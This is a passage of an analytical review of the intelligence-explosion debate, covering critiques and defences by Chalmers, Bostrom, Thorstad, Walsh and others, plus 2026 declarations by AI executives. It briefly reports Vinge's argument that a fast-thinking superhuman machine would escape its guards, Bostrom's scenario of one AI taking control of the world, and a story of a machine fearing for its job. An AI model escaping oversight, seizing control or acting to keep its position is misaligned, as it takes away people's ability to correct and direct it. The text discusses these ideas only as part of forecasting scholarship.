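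Some critics object to this whole way of predicting the future. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming Singularity, because being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely. He gave the examples of domed cities and commuting by jet pack, which people expected when he was a child and which never arrived, and added that processing power is not "pixie dust". His examples are a good warning against confident forecasts, and his remark about processing power counts against any version of the Singularity that relies on hardware alone. But Good and Vinge gave a reason for their prediction, that a better designer can design a better designer, and Pinker's examples do not show a flaw in that reasoning.

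In a chapter written with Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser (2012) accepts a more precise objection to detailed stories about the future, citing the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. If a story needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only a 35% chance. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore defend three claims instead of a detailed story: that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that the result could be disastrous or hugely beneficial. They also set aside other ideas associated with the word "singularity". Defending fewer claims makes their argument less fragile, but the second claim still depends on how the whole dispute over the feedback loop is resolved.

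### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, criticized Kurzweil's version in an October 2011 essay with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They wrote that Kurzweil's laws are only statements about past rates of progress and "will work until they don't". They added that a Singularity would need much smarter software as well as faster hardware, and they believed that writing such software required a scientific understanding of human thought that barely existed.

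They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. The economist Kling reprints their main example, the brain, in *The Complexity Brake*. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, they argued, but evolution has shaped each brain structure for its own purpose, and researchers find more variation the closer they look. Kling suspected that the same brake slows research on cancer and the economy.

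Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that sets the two essays side by side, reproduces three of Kurzweil's answers.

First, he compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one particle, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. Similarly, individual projects may be unpredictable while the price and capacity of computing follow a regular path. The comparison is weak because a gas has an enormous number of particles that move almost independently, while technology projects share investors, suppliers and physical limits. For example, the most advanced chip factories all buy their printing machines from ASML.

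Second, he accused Allen of confusing one technology with the whole trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, but by then researchers were looking for a replacement, and they found the transistor. Such replacements have happened more than once, which is real evidence for his view. The blog objects that past success in solving hard problems does not guarantee future success, and the stall in clock speeds is an example of a trend that no replacement revived. The trend in computing per dollar did not break, so whether a forecaster saw a break depended on which measure they followed.

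Third, he argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed. If every circuit were unique, describing the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design is in the genome and, by Kurzweil's estimate, takes only tens of millions of bytes, so the brain must repeat patterns many times. This weakens the claim that every circuit has its own design, but it shows less about how hard the brain is to understand. A short set of instructions can produce very complicated behaviour, and the genome works only inside living cells that do much of the building.

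*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, breaks Allen's argument into steps. Allen argued that to get human-level software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy it, or create something equivalent from scratch, and he considered each unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts concluded that he had given too little evidence to judge his claims about the pace of progress, and that better measurements were needed.

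Later progress in AI came mostly by the third route. Engineers train language models on huge amounts of text, and those models now write processor designs, although nobody has worked out the foundations of human thought. Allen and Greaves overestimated how much people would have to understand in advance, at least for abilities like these. Their brake is better supported as a claim about effort, since chip research did become much harder. But the difficulty didn't grow fast enough to keep a loop run by machines from accelerating.

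### S-curves and a chart that points to the present

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, argues that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. In the simplest S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so it has dropped by only a tenth when a technology is at a tenth of its ceiling, and by half when it is halfway there. Early data therefore fit both curves about equally well, and a good exponential fit does not show that growth will last. But Modis cannot determine where the ceiling is from the same data either.

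In a 2021 article, he also tested for an exponential trend by looking for recent milestones as important as the internet, the transistor, nuclear energy or the discovery of the structure of DNA. He wrote that such a trend should have produced five in the previous twenty years, but he found none. The result depends heavily on his judgement of importance, and the importance of recent events is hard to judge. His article appeared the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

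Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note more generally in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that improvement in a field of technology has tended to level off in an S-curve instead of turning into a singularity. Kurzweil accepts this for individual technologies and relies on new ones to take over. Vinge did the same in his 2005 slides, where the hardware trend runs along the tops of the curves of individual technologies. This point has less force against Good's argument, because a feedback loop could produce superintelligence long before it reached the top of an S-curve.

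Another criticism concerns Kurzweil's most famous chart. It plots major events, from the origin of life to the computer, by how long ago they happened and how much time passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards zero as they near the present. The writer Kevin Kelly objected in 2006 that such a chart points to "now" no matter when someone draws it.

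Suppose, for example, that a historian who remembers recent events in more detail lists events from 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. The gaps between them are 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, and if they keep halving, they reach zero today. A historian with the same habit in 1900 would have found that they reached zero in 1900.

Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers also accused Kurzweil of choosing the events arbitrarily. Kurzweil responded by plotting lists from fifteen independent sources, which gave a similar line. That is a reasonable answer to Myers but not to Kelly, because all the compilers lived recently and may share the same bias towards recent events. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had noticed a similar pattern himself, warned that it might be an illusion of memory. Measured quantities such as transistor density are much better evidence for Kurzweil because they don't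 depend on anyone's judgment of which events are important, but they cover only decades, while his chart was supposed to cover billions of years.

### Predicting what a superintelligence would do

Vinge's version has its own difficulty. If nobody can understand a superintelligence before it exists, it is unclear how anyone can infer that it would build a better one.

Yudkowsky illustrated the barrier with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Predicting where Deep Blue will move requires playing at its level. But the same example suggests the best reply, which is that someone who cannot predict its individual moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur. That prediction requires knowing the machine's goal and roughly how good it is, but not how it will win.

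Vinge reasoned this way himself when he argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners who think a million times faster than their guards. He wrote that there was "little doubt" that such a prisoner would find a way out within years of the prisoner's own time, but he did not claim to know how.

Applied to the loop, the reply supports the prediction that a superhuman designer will probably build a better machine if it is trying to and a better one is within reach. Each condition needs separate support. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning, but a superintelligence might not want a successor, as in the story Good cited about the machine that feared for its job. Its owners might give it that goal, or it might find greater ability useful for almost any other goal. The second condition matters because even a perfect chess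 player cannot win a lost position. A superhuman designer might find that the next improvement needs ten years of experiments or is physically impossible.

People also don't have to predict everything in advance. They can test whether a new chip is faster without following its designer's reasoning, and they can repeat the test after each round. The barrier is lowest at the start of the loop, when the machines are only slightly better than people, and it rises with every round.

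The reply keeps Good's argument but gives up the strongest version of Vinge's. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Stewart Brand summarises a talk in which Vinge expected a transformation so profound that what comes after it is "unknowable". If everything after it were unknowable, nobody could know that machines would keep improving. In 2005 Vinge more mildly called what lies beyond "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, and added that nothing need become infinite. On this milder version, someone could predict that machines will improve while having no idea what daily life will be like.

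### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the Singularity had begun. On 25 July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026) quote the remark in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* and argue that he is wrong.

News organisations explained this sentence using different definitions of the singularity. Fortune (2026) defined it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) described it as the point where AI-driven progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it, which is close to Vinge's definition. Altman's own use is closer to Kurzweil's, though he borrows the "event horizon" metaphor from Vinge's school. As Khaleej Times notes, he had argued in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*,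 that humanity was already past the "event horizon", and he expects AI to take over research and coding gradually, without one dramatic breakthrough.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar announcement on 17 October in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He described a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and those improvements make better AI possible. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) instead explains his "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control.

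Clark's loop is closest to Good's, but it runs through all of science and still includes people. He expects human scientists to each supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts. He also cited an estimate by Anthropic's economists that US output could reach $44 trillion in 2030, almost 50% more than today. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that this figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios, which assumes that AI systems can repeatedly improve themselves, so it is not evidence that the loop has started. The mildest scenario gives $34.1 trillion.

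Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", which also suggests a gradual transition.

Whether these declarations are true depends on the definition. By Kurzweil's, the Singularity is still well ahead, since he expects machine intelligence to exceed that of all human brains combined only around 2045. Vinge required a greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress. Khaleej Times points out that Altman was not claiming that OpenAI had built an AI with general human-level ability, or one that can improve itself endlessly. Clark's scientists with their thousands of AI assistants might qualify by Vinge's third route, in which people and computers become superhuman together, but only if the teams can think of things that no human could, not just work faster. Good's explosion requires each gain in ability to produce another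 of comparable size, and testing that requires measuring how much each AI system speeds up the making of the next.

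## Chalmers and Bostrom: the argument from smarter designers, and Thorstad's reply

Good assumed that each gain in ability would produce another of comparable size. In 2010 Chalmers made that assumption explicit by breaking the prediction into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence as he defines it. Each step of his argument assumes the absence of what he calls defeaters:

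1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Most advocates of the Singularity expect it much sooner. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

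A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. It could be a war, a ban, or a machine's lack of motivation to build a successor. A next machine that is too hard to design is not a defeater, because the designers then lack the ability and premise 3 is false. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. But Chalmers counts shortages of energy and money as defeaters, so his conclusion could still be true if the loop stalled for lack of power stations.

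Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the second argument. Intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and we could not tell this from our own existence, because only species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to rest the premise mainly on brain simulation. Some philosophers hold that a simulated brain would not really think, but he avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

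Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily improve the method to get a more intelligent child. Brain simulation has the same weakness, since making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because engineers can make the system more intelligent by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. He thinks people will either reach human-level AI by an extendible method or soon find such a method with the AI's help.

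Premise 3 contains Good's loop. Chalmers assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis holds, and the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design a machine 10% more intelligent than any they could have produced. The thesis does not have to hold for every kind of machine or forever. If a superintelligence needs a hundred times human intelligence, for example, 49 rounds of 10% gains are enough.

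### How the gain per round decides the outcome

Small departures from the thesis change the result enormously. Every sequence in this table starts at a level of 1, and its first gain is 10%.

| Gain in successive rounds | Level after 10 rounds | Level after 50 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%... (halves each time) | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%... (shrinks by a tenth each time) | 1.88 | 2.64 | never |
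| 10%, 9.1%, 8.3%... (adds 0.1 each time) | 2 | 6 | 990 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%... | 2.59 | 117 | 49 |
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%... (grows by a tenth each time) | 4.36 | about 10²⁰ | 20 |

The sequence in the first row, Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, stalls almost at once. The second never rises above 2.65, even though each gain is nine-tenths of the previous one. After three rounds it is at 1.30 and the sequence with steady gains is at 1.33, so an observer could easily confuse a loop that will stall with one that will reach superintelligence.

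Diminishing returns do not always impose a ceiling, though. If every round takes equally long, a loop with returns to research (r) of 0.5 follows the third row and a loop with an r of 1 follows the fourth. The third row never stops rising, but it takes twenty times as many rounds as the fourth to reach 100. A loop levels off, as in the first two rows, only if r keeps falling towards zero.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of Chalmers's commentators, objected that ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a minimum increase in every round, so McDermott had to attack the proportionality thesis, which guarantees that minimum. The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't support the thesis. Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on the thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

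Chalmers's evidence for it is brief. He expects 10% more intelligence to bring intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next gain larger than 10%. He also observes that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the programmable computer and helped to create it, while an average person would have created nothing of importance.

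A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences pointed out that the bare argument would also predict a "teaching explosion." A superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how much any pupil can learn. Chalmers suggests that AI design may avoid these problems. A designer of machines can replace the "brain" that limits the pupil, but removing that limit doesn't establish that better designers will produce proportionately better machines.

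As a fallback, he argues that the machines could still become faster and more numerous if gains in intelligence ran out. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He suggests that such a being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even if a human genius could have had each of its individual thoughts. This argument relies on the speed explosion, so it faces the same bottlenecks. The Manhattan Project had to build factories to separate uranium, and faster thought would not have built them in a second.

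Chalmers considers two other ways the argument could fail. The ability that improves itself might be a narrow one, such as programming, and have little connection with the abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace. Or the machines might be able to create successors but never do so. He thinks a lack of motivation, or a deliberate decision to stop, is the most likely obstacle to an explosion.

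### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the same problem as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is close to a definition, so everything depends on how the two quantities change as the system improves. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I:

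- If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I², and there is a finite-time singularity.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out, and growth is linear.

Bostrom's main example uses falling recalcitrance. According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence in this example doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures match Moravec's equation for people working alongside machines, with an old doubling time of 18 months. Bostrom thinks the rise to superintelligence will very likely take between minutes and a few years.

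By Thorstad's count, Bostrom offers five reasons to expect low recalcitrance:

- After the first successful brain simulation, engineers could quickly make many improvements, such as leaving out unnecessary detail.
- A system could gain a lot from more knowledge, for example by reading the whole Library of Congress.
- It could run on more or faster hardware.
- A single clever insight about software might be all that is missing.
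- Once its general reasoning became good enough, it could turn that reasoning on its own design.

Thorstad finds the first three plausible but far too weak to support an explosion. He remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has "only taken us so far". He thinks the last two restate what Bostrom has to prove. That seems fair, since each describes how an explosion could happen without giving evidence that it will.

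### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, approached recalcitrance in terms of what a mind gains by investing in itself, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system with more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms can do more thinking, which it uses to improve its computers and algorithms again. If the returns are high enough, the investment keeps growing.

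Yudkowsky, who did not claim to know the curve of returns, proposed that each side in the dispute write its expected returns as a formula, so that historical observations could rule some of the formulas out. This is a better test than comparing intuitions about Turing. The economists' measurements of r are a version of it, though they cover the returns to human research.

Yudkowsky draws some of his evidence from human evolution. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution should stop enlarging brains once the benefit of a little more tissue no longer outweighs the energy it uses. But the brains of human ancestors kept growing for a very long time. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the survival benefit of extra brain tissue was rising, presumably because better wiring made each addition more useful. He warns against treating brain size as a direct measure of how intelligence scales.

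Other explanations fit the same fossils. If food became easier to get, for example, larger brains could have become worth the energy they used even if returns had not risen. Evolution is also a poor model of the feedback loop, because larger-brained ancestors did not design the brains of their children. At most, the fossils suggest that returns on brain tissue did not fall steeply on the way to human intelligence, which makes it a little less likely that they collapse just above it.

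### Benthall on prediction, and Hutter on the upper bound

Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) uses Bostrom's formula to argue for the opposite conclusion. If recalcitrance rises with intelligence as fast as optimisation power does, growth is only linear. Recalcitrance would rise this way if a system made the easy improvements first and had to search longer for each later one. Benthall goes too far in saying that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Thorstad notes that Bostrom expected brain simulation to run into diminishing returns.

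Benthall's more original argument concerns prediction, which he considers a part of any intelligence that can improve itself. An ideal predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Benthall finds only four ways for such a predictor to improve:

- It can calculate the update more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
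- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better initial probabilities, but it can't choose these intelligently without using data, and then it is simply learning from data.
- It can obtain better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

He concludes that a system can't go far by rewriting its own algorithms. It needs hardware and data, and how hard those are to get depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence.

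The list is useful, but the first two limits matter little unless real systems are already close to them. Exact Bayesian updating over every relevant hypothesis would take far more computation than anyone has, so practical systems use approximations, and improving these can bring large gains for a long time. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training code show, on a small scale, that algorithms can still get better. Benthall's point about data is much harder to answer. A program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself, but someone has to make and heat a new transistor material to find out how it behaves at high temperature.

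In his 2012 commentary *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. Performance on some tasks clearly does. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot improve, however much computing power it receives, and perfect Bayesian updating is a similar limit. In a task with an upper bound, an explosion has to end. Chalmers expects any bound on intelligence as a whole to lie well above people, because evolution produced human intelligence quite recently and it would be surprising if it had happened to stop close to the limit.

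Hutter also asked who would notice an explosion. Suppose a society of minds lives in a simulated world, and faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings by the same factor. The minds would notice no change, because their clocks and conversations would speed up along with their thoughts. In its survey of such critiques, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) therefore places Hutter among the writers who ask what is accelerating.

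Chalmers agrees that the members of such a society might not detect a uniform speedup, but he doubts that the speedup would be uniform. Some processes would remain at the old speed, and better algorithms would change how the minds think as well as how fast. If the society ran a thousand times faster than people but still depended on outside chip factories, its members would notice that they had to wait 500 of their own years for a chip that takes six months to make.

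### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad disputes a more specific claim than Good's explosion or Chalmers's conclusion. The claim is that machines that improve themselves will undergo sustained, accelerating growth in general intelligence until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level. His five reasons are for doubting the growth.

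Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth usually ends, and he gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the forecast Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. A model's good fit to past growth is therefore poor evidence that growth will continue through many more doublings.

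The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research spending on agriculture in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

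Thorstad is right that machines would also find new ideas harder to come by, but in a closed loop each discovery also adds to the research effort. Growth slows only if difficulty rises faster than that effort. In chip research, each doubling of density took about 14% more effort than the last, while a loop run by machines could double the available effort each time. The drug figures may come from a field where difficulty rises faster than effort, although regulators, trials and patients also take time that cleverer researchers can't save.

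Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, the steps that nobody can speed up limit how fast an algorithm can run, and he argues that the same holds for a loop that has to mine materials and build factories. He says in his detailed discussion that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary that one is enough to halt an explosion. His argument supports only the first claim, because such a bottleneck limits the loop's speed without stopping it.

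Fourth, growth runs into physical constraints. Chips produce too much heat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But physics leaves room for roughly a three-million-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of AI chips, so these limits matter more for the next decade of chip-making than for whether an explosion is possible. Some of them, such as shortages of energy and money, also count as defeaters under Chalmers's definition, so they don't refute his conclusion.

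The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting, and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each area, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. The most advanced chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

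### Why the fifth reason matters most

Bostrom used the history of computing to argue that recalcitrance falls. He supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Each doubling would then add twice as many units of capacity as the one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit would halve, which gives recalcitrance of 1/I. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant, since research on chips rose 18-fold, and that capacity is not intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

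The first correction weakens Bostrom's argument much less than Thorstad suggests, because recalcitrance is effort per *unit* of improvement, while the 18-fold rise is in effort per *doubling*. Between 1971 and 2014, yearly research effort grew 18-fold and transistor density grew about three-million-fold. At a steady percentage growth rate, the number of transistors added each year also grew about three-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Under Bostrom's assumption of constant effort, it would have fallen by a factor of about three million. If intelligence were proportional to density, the corrected figures would still produce a finite-time singularity in Bostrom's formula.

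The second correction changes the result completely. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, each further unit of intelligence requires another doubling, which takes 14% more effort than the one before. Recalcitrance then rises exponentially, and the loop eventually slows down, as it did under Vinge's half-joking law of software. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on the relation between hardware and intelligence.

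His evidence about that relation depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly but its odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty, writing that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. The evidence from weather forecasting is harder to attribute to the choice of scale.

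The relevant measure for the loop is how much faster a better machine gets research done, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts show. Thorstad's fifth reason is therefore a good objection to inferring an explosion from hardware alone, as Bostrom does in this passage, but it doesn't settle how quickly AI research would accelerate if AI did it.

### Turing as evidence

Thorstad makes a stronger case against Chalmers's evidence. Turing's work is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. A sceptic can accept that the proportionality thesis held then and still expect it to fail later.

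The example also switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. If Chalmers means design ability throughout, the loop works only if Turing's machines were better designers than Turing, but they could not design anything. It is also not obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person.

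These objections seem decisive against the example. The thesis could still be true, especially in the limited form Chalmers needs, which covers one type of machine and perhaps fifty rounds. But he gives no other observation to support it.

### Replies to Thorstad and the burden of proof

The most direct reply is *Rebooting the singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, whose work on r for chips supports the case for acceleration. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

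When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper online, a reader questioned the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to computing power, arguing that copies of an AI system share their blind spots, while two people bring different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava. Copies of her would start out identical but could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that hires more people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would fall into groupthink. If copies add little to each other's work, the loop needs a higher r to accelerate.

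The same reader found that the paper gave the lower end of a range for r as 0.082 when its source had 0.82, and Kirk-Giannini agreed that this needed correcting. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, is for software for a type of optimisation problem. It includes values of r at which the loop slows down as well as values at which it accelerates.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between the two camps. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but says it is credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

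The burden of proof depends on which of these claims is at stake. Anyone who predicts superintelligence within months has to show that high returns will last through many rounds, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom shows this. But their failure to show it is not evidence that the prediction is false. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 working paper but changed this to "undersupported" in the published version. His arguments justify the later word. Yet he still writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". To support that, he would have to show that returns will fall too fast, and his second, third and fourth reasons don't show this.

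Chalmers's timetable also requires slower growth than the explosion Thorstad argues against. A hundredfold increase within thirty years takes growth of about 17% a year. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubles every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for the explosion he has in mind, but it would easily satisfy Chalmers's "within decades". Hanson complained in 2012 that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is far less than the gap between humans and mice that he uses to define superintelligence.

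Bostrom's fear that a single AI could take control of the world depends partly on its intelligence rising too fast for anyone else to catch up or react. Thorstad points out that anyone who predicts the same catastrophe from a slower rise has to explain how the AI would overcome its rivals, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors. Chalmers thinks the possibility is worth studying even if it is unlikely. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.

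## Walsh, Chollet and Felten: whether intelligence is a quantity that can run away

Chalmers and Thorstad disagreed about how fast machine intelligence could grow, but both were willing to treat it as a quantity. Three computer scientists have objected to that assumption. Toby Walsh doubted that skill at tasks would make a machine good at improving itself. François Chollet denied that intelligence belongs to a brain on its own, and Ed Felten argued that vast increases in computing power bring only modest gains in skill.

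### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh (2016) predicted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that a singularity would follow, which he defined as machine intelligence growing exponentially and soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. He gave six reasons for his doubt, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered them one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

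The best-known argument is Walsh's, which borrows Vinge's fast-thinking dog to dispute the idea that faster computers will become smarter. In his later book *2062*, excerpted in Scroll.in, he adds that a faster dog would still dream of chasing squirrels, only more quickly. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment. He compared the dog to the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to transcribe live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

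A faster 286 would succeed at transcribing speech because programmers have already worked out how to do it, whereas a faster dog still couldn't play chess because it has no method for playing. Speed helps a mind that can already do the work slowly, so it would help an AI that can design chips at human speed. Walsh's dog is a good argument against expecting processing power alone to produce superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to a speed explosion that begins with machines as good as human engineers.

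Walsh also doubted that the human level is a special threshold. People differ, so it isn't clear whether a machine must pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. In *2062* he reasons that the tipping point is unlikely to be below the human level, because people could then simulate a machine of that intelligence and start the loop today. But the tipping point could be so far above the human level that people aren't clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

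Yampolskiy answered that humans may be special because a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation that a computer can. But general-purpose computers of the 1940s could do the same with enough memory, and they did not start an intelligence explosion. A better answer is that people now do the research into computers, so a machine that can replace them completes the feedback loop, and the threshold doesn't depend on the human brain being special. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, add a difference between people and machines of equal ability, taken from the physicist Max Tegmark. A person can learn new skills but cannot redesign their evolved brain, while an AI's hardware and software can both be redesigned.

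Walsh thought his argument from "meta-intelligence" was one of the strongest. He distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep Speech 2, a system built by the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than humans, but this did not improve its learning algorithm, which people had to improve themselves.

Yampolskiy agreed that this was probably the strongest objection. He replied that a superintelligence surpasses people in every field, so it must surpass them at AI research too. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish what the machines that come before superintelligence can do. AlphaEvolve provides some early evidence about those machines. It cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so an AI system has now improved the process that produces its successors, which Walsh had said no system had done. But people still chose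 the problem and supplied the test, and a 1% gain is far from a self-sustaining loop.

In Walsh's case for diminishing returns, each gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, so a machine could improve itself for ever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains don't always have a finite total. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ... eventually passes every number, but very slowly. Its total passes 5 after 83 rounds and 10 after 12,367. If every round takes the same time, a machine with such gains would improve without limit, but more and more slowly. Yampolskiy's example therefore counters Walsh's claim about a ceiling but doesn't support an intelligence explosion.

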